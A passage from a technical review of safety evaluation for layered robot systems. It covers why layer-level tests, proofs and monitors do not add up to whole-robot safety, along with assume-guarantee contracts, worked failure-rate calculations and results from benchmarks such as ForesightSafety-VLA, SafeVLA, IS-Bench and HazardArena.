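Recovery can cause damage that the original failure would not have. A robot that retries may press harder, which suited the buckle described earlier but could crack a cup. Reversing the arm's path does not undo a coffee spill, and it may drag a sleeve or cable that has caught on the gripper.

The planner also has to update its description of the scene before a retry. Otherwise, if the cup has fallen and spilled, the planner may send the hand to where the cup used to stand, without accounting for the spill.

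Monitors are least dependable during a recovery. If the calibration rollouts contain few recoveries, the exchangeability assumption is doubtful once one begins. When π0.5 returns for an object it missed, for example, a monitor could easily mistake the recovery for a failure. A second alarm might then stop the robot halfway, with a full cup tilted in its hand. Switching the monitor off until the recovery ends would leave a risky part of the task unmonitored.

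Counts of successful recoveries do not measure the harm done during recovery. *NovaPlan* attributes no failures to its recovery reasoning, but its rule for attributing failures considers whether the next stage could use the output, not whether the robot spilled or broke anything along the way. A direct test would deliberately cause slips and missed grasps, let the robot try to recover, and record forces, spills and contacts until it finished or stopped.

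## Why safe layers need not make a safe robot

A company that builds a kitchen robot may buy the planner from one supplier and the policy from another, then add its own safety filter. The planner's supplier reports how often the plans broke a safety rule, the policy's supplier reports how often the arm hit something, and the company may have a mathematical proof for its filter. The company wants to know whether the whole robot is safe, but these results are layer-level evidence, meaning tests or proofs that concern one layer and take its inputs as given.

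The losses described so far support an argument that layer-level evidence cannot settle this:

1. Evidence about a layer holds under assumptions about that layer's inputs.
2. Those inputs come from the other layers and from a scene that changes.
3. The tests of the other layers do not check those assumptions.
4. Therefore, layer-level evidence alone does not support a claim that the whole robot is safe.

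Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the logic behind this as a formula for proofs about computer-controlled machines. In words, it comes to:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real machine has the property)

A proof about one layer establishes only the first bracket. Without evidence for the second, the proof gives no reason to believe that the real machine has the property, though it may. Tests have a similar limit, because their results apply only to inputs like those tested.

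### How each loss bears on the argument

The proof behind the safety filter AEGIS is the clearest case of evidence that depends on a layer's inputs, because it holds only if a VLM has identified the right obstacle. Planner tests also assume correct inputs. The CAPSafe scores, for example, apply to a planner that makes no perception errors.

The second premise is that inputs come from other layers and a changing scene. Cases of outdated information, such as a message sent before someone swapped the cups, support this premise. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, makes the broader claim that failures "rarely remain confined to their layer of origin".

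The third premise, that nobody else's tests check the assumptions, is supported by cases where information is missing, blurred or ignored. A planner test usually ends with the plan, and a filter test usually starts with a constraint supplied by an engineer, so neither shows whether the constraint gets from the planner to the filter. A plan can also pass its check with a label as coarse as "reachable". Checking a plan is useful only if the policy follows it, and an ordinary success rate does not show whether it does. The policy in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* ignored its planned endpoints and succeeded just as often.

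This premise describes current practice, so a developer could make it false for a particular robot, but there is some evidence that few do. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Authors often left their assumptions about sensing and perception vague and rarely stated any about neural networks, which makes such assumptions hard for another team to test. The survey covers many kinds of machine and ends before most VLAs appeared, so it is only indirect evidence about VLAs. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) similarly observes that developers of systems built on large AI models rarely state how the safety properties of different components are supposed to combine.

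### What kind of evidence, and about what

Kim and colleagues classify safety measures by whether they act during planning, while the policy is generating a movement, or during execution. They also classify them by whether the supporting evidence is formal, statistical or empirical, which here means observed.

| Evidence | What it supports | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, such as a proof about a barrier function | A stated property within a stated model | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
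| Statistical, such as a calibrated alarm threshold | A limit on how often a stated failure occurs | Situations unlike the calibration data |
| Empirical, such as a collision rate | What happened in the tested scenarios | Other scenarios, especially rare ones |

A proof is stronger evidence than an observation of the same property, but proofs and observations often concern different properties. A temporal-logic check provides formal evidence about a plan, but 20 force readings from a real arm may be more useful for judging whether the robot will crush a cup. Kim and colleagues conclude that "safety evidence is not interchangeable across layers". A robot with a verified plan can still make unsafe contact, and its monitor can still raise an alarm too late even if the policy keeps to its constraints.

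They also define safety so broadly that no single layer's tests could cover it. Physical safety concerns harm to people, objects and the robot. Procedural safety means following the right order and staying in states from which the robot can recover. Operational safety means not continuing when it has become dangerous to do so, and semantic safety concerns hazardous or misunderstood instructions. A force limit helps with physical safety but does nothing about a robot that has misunderstood which cup the user meant. A robustness test, such as running a policy in dim light, counts as a safety test only if it links the condition to a hazard such as a collision.

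Kim and colleagues classify each paper by the strongest safety claim it supports, which is a weakness of the scheme. A paper that contains a valid proof but reports frequent collisions would count as formal evidence, although a buyer would probably care more about the collisions.

### Why 0.2% can really be 2.1%

A calculation with invented figures shows how much an unchecked assumption can matter. Suppose every task has one constraint. The planner omits it in 2% of tasks, and the policy breaks 2% of the constraints it receives. In tests of the filter alone, it stopped 95% of violations. Assume for now that the policy always breaks a constraint it has not received.

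Someone who combined the three test reports might reason that violations arise in about 4% of tasks and that the filter lets 5% of them through:

(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02) × 0.05 ≈ 0.002

That is 0.2% of tasks. But the engineers who tested the filter had given it the constraint each time. The filter cannot enforce a constraint that the planner left out, so all of those violations get through:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.02 × 0.05) ≈ 0.021

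The true figure is 2.1%, more than ten times as high. At 50 tasks a day, the robot would break a constraint about once a day rather than once every ten days. All three test reports are correct, but the calculation wrongly applies the filter's 95% to violations unlike any the filter was tested on.

The mistake can also lead developers to fix the wrong layer. Halving the planner's omissions would lower violations from 2.1% to 1.1%. A perfect filter would lower them only to 2.0%, although the first formula implies that it would eliminate them.

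Real policies may do better, since many would keep a cup roughly level without being told to. If only a quarter of the omissions led to a violation, the true figure would be 0.6%. Combining the test reports would give 0.12%, which is still too low by a factor of about five.

### Accidents in which every part works

Safety engineers knew of this problem long before robots used learned policies. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a false signal. The software's engineers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both performed correctly. But the software relied on an assumption about its input, and no test of the legs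 alone would have shown that the assumption was false.

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, therefore calls safety an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts of a system interact. An engineer can determine a valve's reliability by examining it, but whether the valve makes a chemical plant safe depends on the rest of the plant. *Safety-III* gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but more dangerous to fire in the mall.

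She also says that engineers who analyse a system part by part assume that separating the parts does not distort the property they care about, that results for the parts can add up to a result for the whole, and that the interactions between parts are fully known and fairly simple. The last assumption is especially doubtful for a robot with a learned policy, because nobody has a complete description of how such a policy responds to every possible wording of a step. The robot that picked up corn when told to grasp a screw illustrates this problem.

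Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue that safety "is not compositional" across time or layers, because individually safe actions can add up to something dangerous. This is a reasonable warning about today's robots, but it is too strong as a general rule. Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control to a design that divides the airspace into sectors, limits the handovers between them and keeps aircraft well apart. Designers can therefore build systems whose parts interact in few and predictable ways.

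Ma and colleagues also point out a problem that is easier to act on: the layers of a robot rarely pass information about their uncertainty to one another. A planner that assigns a 70% probability to the left cup being full sends the same message, "take the left cup", as one that assigns 99%. The policy therefore receives no signal that it should look into the cup first.

### Defence in depth

Robot developers reply that they do not rely on any single layer. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only where the holes line up. The safeguards include semantic, physical and operational measures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot, recommends combining the VLA with a reasoning model for semantic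 safety, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and hardware safety mechanisms.

If the layers fail independently, four layers that each miss 10% of dangers would together miss only 0.01%. Extra layers have also helped in experiments. AEGIS, for example, prevented most of π0.5's collisions. *LEASH* (2026) added safety gates and a shared set of safety rules to robots run by eight different planners. On a benchmark of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, hazard rates fell for every planner, and task success did not suffer.

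For some harms, testing a single layer can be enough. A hardware limit on motor torque works whatever the planner and policy send, so an engineer who has tested it can make a sound claim about how hard the arm can push without assuming anything about what they send. But the limit cannot prevent harms that take little force, such as pouring coffee over a laptop.

Most other safeguards need information from elsewhere, and then the benefit depends on how far their failures are related:

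P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

An engineer can replace the last factor with the second safeguard's ordinary miss rate only if the failures are independent. In the example above, the filter's ordinary miss rate was 5%, but it missed every violation that followed from an omission.

One way to make the failures less dependent on each other is to give the filter its own source of constraints, such as a second model that reads the user's original request. If that model recovered 90% of the omitted constraints, the share of unsafe tasks would fall from 2.1% to about 0.4%.

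However, the second model may struggle with the same requests and scenes as the first. Suppose two models each miss 2% of hazards, and all the misses occur in the dimmest tenth of scenes, where each model misses 20%. Even if their mistakes within those scenes are unrelated, both miss the hazard in

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4%

of all cases, ten times the 0.04% that independence would give. Dulac and colleagues describe a similar failure in an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once. Mechanics had left the sealing rings off the new oil plugs in every engine, so having three engines gave no protection against that mistake.

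In Google DeepMind's newest system, some of the layers share a model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, interprets the user's instructions, plans the steps and directs the VLA. The same model also detects people nearby and can bring the robot to a safe stop. If it misreads the scene, its plan and its safety response may both be wrong. The controllers and hardware mechanisms are more independent, but they have less information about what the user wants.

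The company's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark does test across one boundary, measuring whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to a VLA and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The company does not claim that these separate tests add up to a known level of safety. The VLA's safety tests measured collision rates, quality of movement and performance in unfamiliar conditions, mainly on standing robots with two arms. The company's safety page states that the function that stops the robot when people are nearby "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, developers can connect the model to control software of their choice, so a customer may well run a combination that nobody has tested.

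How independent the layers' failures need to be depends on the failure rate the developer will accept. If the planner misses 2% of constraints and the developer wants the planner and the next check to both miss no more than 0.1%, the check has to catch at least 95% of the constraints the planner missed. The developer can measure this by running the check on a collection of the planner's failures. Catching 95% of ordinary cases doesn't show that the check will catch 95% of those failures.

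### Contracts between layers

A stronger objection is that engineers already have a method for building safe systems out of safe parts. It is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and it gives each component a contract that says what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the notation

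⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩

which means that component C guarantees G whenever the assumption A holds. If the guarantee of each component implies the assumption of the next, the contracts link up, and the last guarantee holds for the whole chain.

For the full cup, with the limits used in earlier examples, the contracts might look like this:

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The request contains every condition that matters, and the scene description is correct | Each step names the right cup and includes the limits: tilt below 10 degrees, at least 10 cm from the laptop, landing at 2 cm per second or less |
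| Policy | The step uses words the policy has learned and gives the limits in a form it can use | The commanded movement carries the named cup and keeps to the limits |
| Controller and filter | The commanded movement keeps to the limits, and the stored weight of the cup and position of the laptop are correct | The actual movement keeps to the limits |

These contracts do not fit together yet. The planner guarantees that it names the right cup, but not that it uses words the policy has learned. The controller needs the cup's weight, which the policy's guarantee does not cover. An engineer who writes the contracts down can find both gaps before the robot moves and close them by restricting the planner's vocabulary and passing on the fact that the cup is full.

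Once every link holds and someone has checked it, the third premise is false for this robot, and the argument no longer applies. The robot's safety then follows from the safety of its layers, at least under the conditions in the contracts.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this approach. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. The first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan that left out the water or took a running camera through a bathroom. The second layer checks whether the robot may act under current conditions. It blocks the visit to one room because of a clinical procedure and limits the robot's speed in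 a badly lit corridor. The third layer controls the robot's movement. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could do all this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

Their contracts hold with a probability, and the chain rule combines them:

P(all hold) = P(first holds) × P(second holds, given the first) × P(third holds, given both)

This gives the right answer for the earlier example. The planner passes on the constraint in 98% of tasks, and the policy and filter together keep it in 99.9% of those. The product is 97.9%, so 2.1% of tasks are unsafe. If nobody has measured the conditional probabilities, a cruder rule is to add up the layers' failure rates, which works even if the layers don't fail independently. If three layers each keep their contract in 99% of tasks, all three will keep theirs in at least 97%. For a robot with 50 tasks a day,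 that allows up to 1.5 failures a day on average.

The layers of a real robot also depend on each other in loops. The policy relies on the planner to name the right cup, while the planner relies on reports from execution to track what has happened to that cup. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding* deals with such circular contracts, in which each component's obligations are justified by those of the others. A common way to make this reasoning sound is to go one step at a time, requiring each layer to meet its obligations at the next step if every layer has met them so far. A single stale belief can break that condition, and the contracts then no longer guarantee that the robot will behave well, although it still may.

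### Assumptions about images and words

Engineers who use contracts still have to write the assumptions and check that they hold. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) calls finding suitable assumptions and guarantees the main challenge of the method. For a robot, the hardest assumptions and guarantees concern images and language.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides a system into two halves. Established methods can analyse the first half, which is the controller and the machine's motion, but camera images and the network that interprets them are much harder to analyse precisely. The analysis of the first half therefore relies on an assumption about the second. This assumption can be a limit on error, which researchers call a perception contract. *Refining Perception Contracts*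 (2023) applies the idea to aircraft that land by camera. For the kitchen robot, the contract could require the detector to locate the laptop to within 2 centimetres. The filter can then add 2 centimetres to its margin and still keep the hand 10 centimetres away.

Somebody still has to show that the detector is that accurate in this kitchen, including when there is steam in the air or a newspaper half covers the laptop. No formula describes every image the camera might produce, so the evidence has to come from samples. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) works within this limit by combining a safety analysis of a model with a check of that model where the robot will work, and both parts of the resulting guarantee are probabilities.

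Another approach keeps images out of the safety decision. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses one module to reduce images and language to a short summary. A separate module chooses the action from that summary and simple measurements, such as distances and the robot's own position. This separation is meant to make formal verification possible, because many constraints depend only on those measurements. The method would suit a limit on the tilt of the hand, but the need for that limit depends on what is in the cup, which distances and joint positions do not show.

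Contracts between a language model and a motion planner have similar limits. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), the language model can only issue commands in a fixed format, with named objects and limited parameters. Software rejects malformed commands, then checks that the arm can make each movement without hitting anything in the scene model. This noticeably improved reliability in the paper's comparisons. But "pick up cup 2" can pass both checks whether the cup is full or empty, so an approved movement could still spill the cup's contents.

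The planner's first assumption in the table, that the request contains every condition that matters, is the hardest to check. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns software agents, gives the example of a payment that an agent has recorded as within budget. The record does not show whether the service charged extra fees. The paper notes that a proof about a system relies on a model, and cannot establish that the model matches the world. If nobody has written a condition about hot drinks, the planner, policy and controller can all meet their contracts while the robot hands a scalding cup to a child. The open problems listed by Bensalem and colleagues include translating informal wishes into checkable rules and keeping contracts valid as conditions change.

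Contracts are still an improvement, because written assumptions can be tested. They answer the argument when the limits are geometric, since engineers can state the assumptions and measure how often they hold. They help much less with conditions that depend on what the user meant or what is inside a cup.

### How strong the argument is

According to this argument, safety tests of single layers are not enough to establish that the whole robot is safe. The argument does not show that any particular robot is unsafe, because one layer may make up for another's mistakes. For example, a policy may keep every cup level even when the planner does not tell it to.

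Layer tests are still useful because they are usually cheaper than tests of whole tasks and help to locate faults. Calculating a figure for the whole robot with the chain rule also requires figures for its layers. Leveson says that systems theory adds to the study of individual components rather than replacing it.

A bad test result for one layer can be enough to reject a robot, but good results for every layer are not enough to approve it. For example, if a planner omits a constraint in 2% of tasks and no later layer can get it from another source, even a perfect policy and filter cannot reliably prevent the resulting violations.

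How much evidence a developer needs beyond tests of single layers depends on the safety claim. For a limit on the arm's force, a hardware test may provide nearly all the evidence needed. For "bring the full cup and keep it upright", the developer also needs measurements that span several layers. In the worked example, the filter stops none of the violations when the planner has omitted the constraint, and measuring that share would have exposed the error.

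## What tests of whole tasks find that success rates hide

A success rate counts how often a robot reaches its goal, whatever happens on the way, so a delivery that spills half the coffee counts the same as one that spills none. To separate them, a tester has to record both whether the robot reached the goal and whether it broke a safety condition, which gives four outcomes:

| Outcome | Goal reached | Condition broken | With the full cup |
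|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | Yes | No | The cup arrives full |
| Unsafe success | Yes | Yes | The cup arrives half empty, with coffee on the floor |
| Safe failure | No | No | The robot cannot get a good grip and leaves the cup on the counter |
| Unsafe failure | No | Yes | The robot knocks the cup over onto the laptop |

Suppose two robots each deliver a cup of coffee in 90 of 100 attempts, but the first spills coffee in 5 of those deliveries and the second in 45. Both have a success rate of 90%, although their rates of safe success are 85% and 45%. The ten failures could also be cups left on the counter or cups knocked over, and the failure rate would be 10% either way.

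### Four outcomes in 66 scenarios

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports all four outcomes. Its 66 scenarios, built in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, are more dangerous versions of existing tasks. Some add a hazard, such as hot cookware. Others tighten a limit, such as the permitted contact force, or require the robot to act in a certain order, such as steadying a container before pouring. Software monitors force, heat, clearance from obstacles and edges, the distance between the arms, and the order of actions.

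For each of these, the software calculates a margin q, such as the permitted force minus the measured force. A negative margin is a violation. A margin between zero and a threshold ε is only a warning, but the robot already incurs a cost:

cost of one step = g(max(0, ε − q))

where g increases with its input. If the hand has to stay 10 centimetres from a laptop and ε is 5 centimetres, the cost starts when the hand comes within 15 centimetres. The cumulative safety cost is the weighted sum of these costs over every step and every kind of hazard.

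The table shows the share of all attempts that ended in each outcome for the four main policies. RDT is a large model for two-armed robots, and the last two are the small imitation-learning policies described earlier.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 |
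| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 |

Unsafe successes look rare partly because these policies seldom succeed. OpenVLA-OFT's successes were unsafe 12.5% of the time, and ACT's 37.5%. Their failures were unsafe more often, at 28.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and 54.4% for ACT.

A weak policy can be unsafe even though it gets little done. Here the weakest policy broke a limit in 49% of its attempts and the strongest in 21%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that more capable policies are generally safer too.

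Both OpenVLA-OFT and ACT did worst near hot objects and best on the order of actions, which suggests that they judge small distances poorly. A further test on ten of the scenarios varied the layout, the wording of the instruction and the camera images. Changing the layout reduced safety most. Ordinary rewording made little difference, but ambiguous and malicious instructions did a lot of harm. When the images got worse, safety declined early, while the policies still seemed to be partly working. Someone watching only the success rate might therefore notice a dirty camera lens too late.

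### A low average and one broken cup

Many tests use a simpler cumulative cost, in which the robot pays 1 for every step at which it breaks a condition. Suppose robot A holds the cup slightly beyond the permitted tilt for 30 steps in every attempt but never spills. Its average cost is 30. Robot B keeps every condition in 99 attempts out of 100. In the other attempt it slams the cup onto the table and breaks it, which takes a single step. Its average cost is

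(99 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 100 = 0.01

By this measure, B is 3,000 times safer than A, although only B has broken a cup. Adding up violations over steps gives a long, slight violation more weight than a short, violent one. Averaging over attempts then leaves the accident with almost no effect on the score.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety scoring to two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks. When a robot exceeded a force limit, the longest excess typically lasted one control step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365. But objects that it tilted too far or pushed aside stayed that way for dozens of steps.

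They therefore score each attempt by its worst violation. With a force limit of 200 N, the score is

severity = (peak force − 200) / 200, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A force of 201 N gets a severity score of 0.005 and a force of 500 N gets 1, whereas in a plain count each is one violation. But the benchmark also averages severity over attempts, so robot B would again score at most 0.01. A buyer would have to see the worst attempts as well as the average to find the broken cup.

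Conversely, a count of violations misses long periods spent close to a limit. Lyu and colleagues also measure exposure time, the number of steps a robot spends in a warning or violation zone. In one successful attempt to lift a pot, the robot spent 62% of the time in at least one such zone. It was too close to something hot for about 40% of the attempt but never crossed the hard limit for heat.

### Training against the cost

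Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used the cumulative cost to train a policy. A simulated mobile robot had to find an object in a home, pick one up, or do both. It paid for getting stuck in corners, touching dangerous equipment, damaging fragile things near its target, toppling objects that stood precariously, and hitting obstacles it had seen earlier but could no longer see. Training maximises the reward for completing tasks, subject to

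average cumulative cost ≤ b

The researchers set the cost limit b to a fifth of the cost reached by FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of policy for success alone. To enforce the limit, training subtracts λ × cost from the reward and adjusts λ, raising it while the average cost is above b.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
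| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, and average success rose by about 3 percentage points. A version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for violations did worse. On the combined task, it succeeded in only 45% of attempts and had a cost of 18.2.

The researchers also gave both robots tasks that were almost impossible, so both had success rates close to zero. Judged by success rate alone, the robots would look equally bad, but FLaRe's average cost was 71.7, largely because it kept colliding with things, while SafeVLA's was 2.2.

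The limit still applies only to an average, and on the combined task the trained robot had about eight violations per attempt. Hu and colleagues object that such training makes safety a soft goal, because nothing enforces the limit once the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) also trains for safety but does not trade reward against average safety cost. It estimates from camera images which situations are still safe, and trains the policy to pursue its task in those and to recover when it gets close to an unsafe one. Across five benchmarks, the safety cost was 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. This too is an average, so it does not show how bad the worst attempt was. Nguyen and colleagues applied a stricter test to their filter on SafeVLA's tasks, counting an attempt as a safe success only if it had no violations.

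### Precautions that come too late

Safety can also depend on when a robot takes a precaution. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to put an apple on a plate. It opens the cabinet and finds that the plate is stained. If it puts the apple on the plate and wipes the plate clean afterwards, an inspection at the end may find nothing wrong.

IS-Bench has 161 simulated household tasks with 388 risks. Unlike the plan-only benchmarks described earlier, it carries out each step before the planner chooses the next. The planner, a VLM, sees the room from five cameras, picks one of 18 ready-made skills, and then receives new images. About a quarter of the risks call for a precaution, such as wiping the plate, before a particular step, and the rest call for one afterwards, such as turning off the stove.

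When given a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, 33.8% safely and 47.5% unsafely. It took 81.5% of the precautions due after a risky step but only 16.7% of those due before one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of safe success, at 42.5%, and took 30.3% of the precautions due before a risky step. The kitchen robot must also take its precaution beforehand, because looking into both cups does no good after it has delivered the wrong cup.

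Lu and colleagues then told the models to list the risks before planning. GPT-4o's unsafe successes fell from 47.5% to 20.0% of tasks, but its failures rose by the same amount, from 18.7% to 46.2%, and its safe successes stayed at 33.8%.

When the prompt spelled out the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o completed 67.5% of the tasks safely. It could often deal with risks once told about them, so much of its earlier trouble was in noticing them. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from early 2025, so current planners may do considerably better.

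### The same movement with a dangerous object

In most of the tests above, the request is harmless and the danger lies in how the robot carries it out. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests requests that are dangerous in themselves. It uses pairs of scenes that need nearly the same movement, but only one scene in each pair is dangerous. For example, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a stove in the other. If the robot fails to put the power bank on the stove, its results with the tray help show whether it avoided the danger or lacked the skill.

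The benchmark has 51 scenarios, and the main experiment used ten pairs. The researchers trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the harmless versions only, then ran about 150 attempts at each version of each task. They also recorded how often the robot reached the brink of harm, for example by bringing a metal utensil up to a power socket, whether or not it completed the task. The table gives averages over the ten pairs.

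| Policy | Harmless version completed | Dangerous version completed | Dangerous version brought to the brink |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

All four policies completed the dangerous tasks nearly as often as the harmless ones. Both rates rose during training, even though the training included no dangerous instructions. The last column shows that many of the failures came very late. On the socket task, NORA completed slightly fewer dangerous attempts than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%), but it reached the point just before completion in 62% of attempts, against 46% for VLA-Adapter.

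Chen and colleagues repeated the test with π0 on a real arm, using an unpowered socket and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. The arm completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. They then added demonstrations of refusal, in which the arm approaches the scene and turns back. After retraining, the arm completed 47.4% of the harmless tasks and 0.4% of the dangerous ones.

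That is a very large improvement, but the refusals came from the same set of scenarios as the test, so it does not show that the arm would refuse an unfamiliar danger. In simulation, the remaining accidents were concentrated in pairs that were hard to tell apart, such as handing a safe or an unsafe object to a baby. A separate VLM that could block the policy caught 77% of dangers on average but missed every threat to property, such as throwing valuables away.

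### Whole tasks without the whole robot

All of these tests run tasks from start to finish, but each leaves out much of the robot or its surroundings:

| Test | Physical contact | People | Layer tested | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForesightSafety-VLA | Simulated | None | Policy | Tabletop tasks, such as lifting a pot |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Simulated, with a small trial on a real arm | None | Policy | Tabletop and kitchen tasks, mostly short |
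| SafeVLA | Simulated, with one task on a real robot | None | Policy | Finding and picking up one object |
| IS-Bench | Ready-made skills | None | Planner | 2 to 15 skills |
| HazardArena | Simulated, with five pairs on a real arm | A mannequin | Policy | Mostly one skill, such as pouring |

The most important gap is that no test has a planner send steps to a learned policy. IS-Bench gives the planner skills written in advance, and the other tests give the instruction straight to the policy. They therefore can't show whether a planner would drop "away from the laptop" from the steps it sends, or whether a policy would ignore part of the plan. Good results on both IS-Bench and ForesightSafety-VLA would still be evidence only about separate layers. HazardArena's results may also look worse than a full robot's would, because it tests the policy without a planner and many planners refuse openly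 harmful commands.

For the same reason, the tests show little about which layer caused an accident. Neither ForesightSafety-VLA nor HazardArena can separate a planner's mistake from a policy's, although ForesightSafety-VLA can separate the effects of layout, wording and images, and HazardArena's harmless scenes help to rule out a lack of skill.

Contact is another weak point of these tests. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator calculates contact only once per step, which smooths out short, hard impacts. In their trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe. The tests also nearly leave out people. In IS-Bench, only the robot's own actions change the scene, so nobody swaps the cups while the robot is looking elsewhere. In most of these tests, the researchers chose the safety conditions, so a good score does not show that a robot would keep to a condition that a particular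 user added.

### How far greater capability makes robots safer

Lyu and colleagues found no conflict between capability and safety, and they argue that robots will become safer largely through better perception, understanding and control. There is a simple reason to expect this. A robot that misjudges distances both fails more and hits more things. Across 18,000 simulated attempts, Fan and colleagues found a violation in 58% of failures but only 22% of successes. If those shares stayed constant, a policy with success rate s would break a condition in

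0.22s + 0.58(1 − s)

of its attempts. That is 40% at a success rate of one half and about 26% at nine in ten. Even a policy that always succeeded would break a condition in 22% of attempts, because success does not rule out a violation.

On RoboCasa-365, Fan and colleagues compared five policies whose success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%. The share of attempts without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%, so the more capable policies were hardly any safer. Unsafe successes made up 20.0% of attempts by the weakest policy and 37.7% of attempts by the strongest. On LIBERO, fifteen policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time still committed violations in 18% to 28% of attempts.

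These percentages depend on where the researchers set the limits, such as 15 degrees for tilt or 5 millimetres for moving a bystander object. In one kitchen task, every successful attempt by every policy counted as unsafe, so the task or the limits may be at fault. But moderate changes to the limits mostly preserved the ranking of the policies.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if greater capability mainly makes policies less clumsy. The four policies in Lyu and colleagues' main comparison all succeeded in less than half of their attempts, so they still had many collisions and dropped objects to avoid. Fan and colleagues tested several much stronger policies and suggest that these stay unsafe because training rewards the right movement or result but does not penalise dangerous ways of achieving it.

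When the request itself is dangerous, a more capable policy does more harm. In HazardArena, OpenVLA-OFT did the least harm because it was the least skilled, whereas its skill had made it the safest of the four policies in ForesightSafety-VLA. A planner that is better at recognising danger could prevent such accidents, but developers would have to measure that ability separately from task completion, since GPT-4o completed more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro on IS-Bench but fewer of them safely.

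Kim and colleagues therefore do not count a gain in capability as direct evidence of safety. Training aimed at safety has worked better in these experiments. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful attempts by π0.5. The two attempts in each pair started from the same scene, but only one was safe, and the policy was trained to prefer that one. On average over three training runs, the share of attempts without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success labels alone could not have taught the policy this preference, because both attempts in every pair had succeeded.

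## What evidence a safety claim about the whole robot needs

None of the whole-task tests above had a planner send steps to a learned policy. To claim that the kitchen robot delivers the full cup safely, a developer therefore needs further evidence, much of it about the handovers. Some of this evidence can be gathered without moving the arm.

### Following each condition down to the motors

The cheapest step is to write down what becomes of every condition at each layer. For the cup, with the limits used in earlier examples, the result might be:

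| Condition | Planner | Policy | Controller and filter | Enforced by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the full cup | Looks into both cups, then names one | "Left cup", with its position marked in the image | Stored weight of a full cup | Policy | Weight measured after the lift |
| Keep it upright | upright U set_down | Tilt below 10 degrees from lift to release | The same limit, and braking below 1.7 m/s² | Filter | Tilt sensor on a test cup |
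| Keep away from the laptop | Names the laptop as an obstacle | Path around it | At least 10 cm, plus the detector's error | Filter | Separate camera above the table |
| Set it down gently | Marks the step as a landing | Slow final approach | Landing at 2 cm/s or less, then low stiffness | Controller | Force sensor under the table |
| Do not hand over a scalding cup | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody |

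The user never mentioned heat, so the last row is empty. An engineer can find this gap before the robot moves and close it, for example by adding a temperature sensor.

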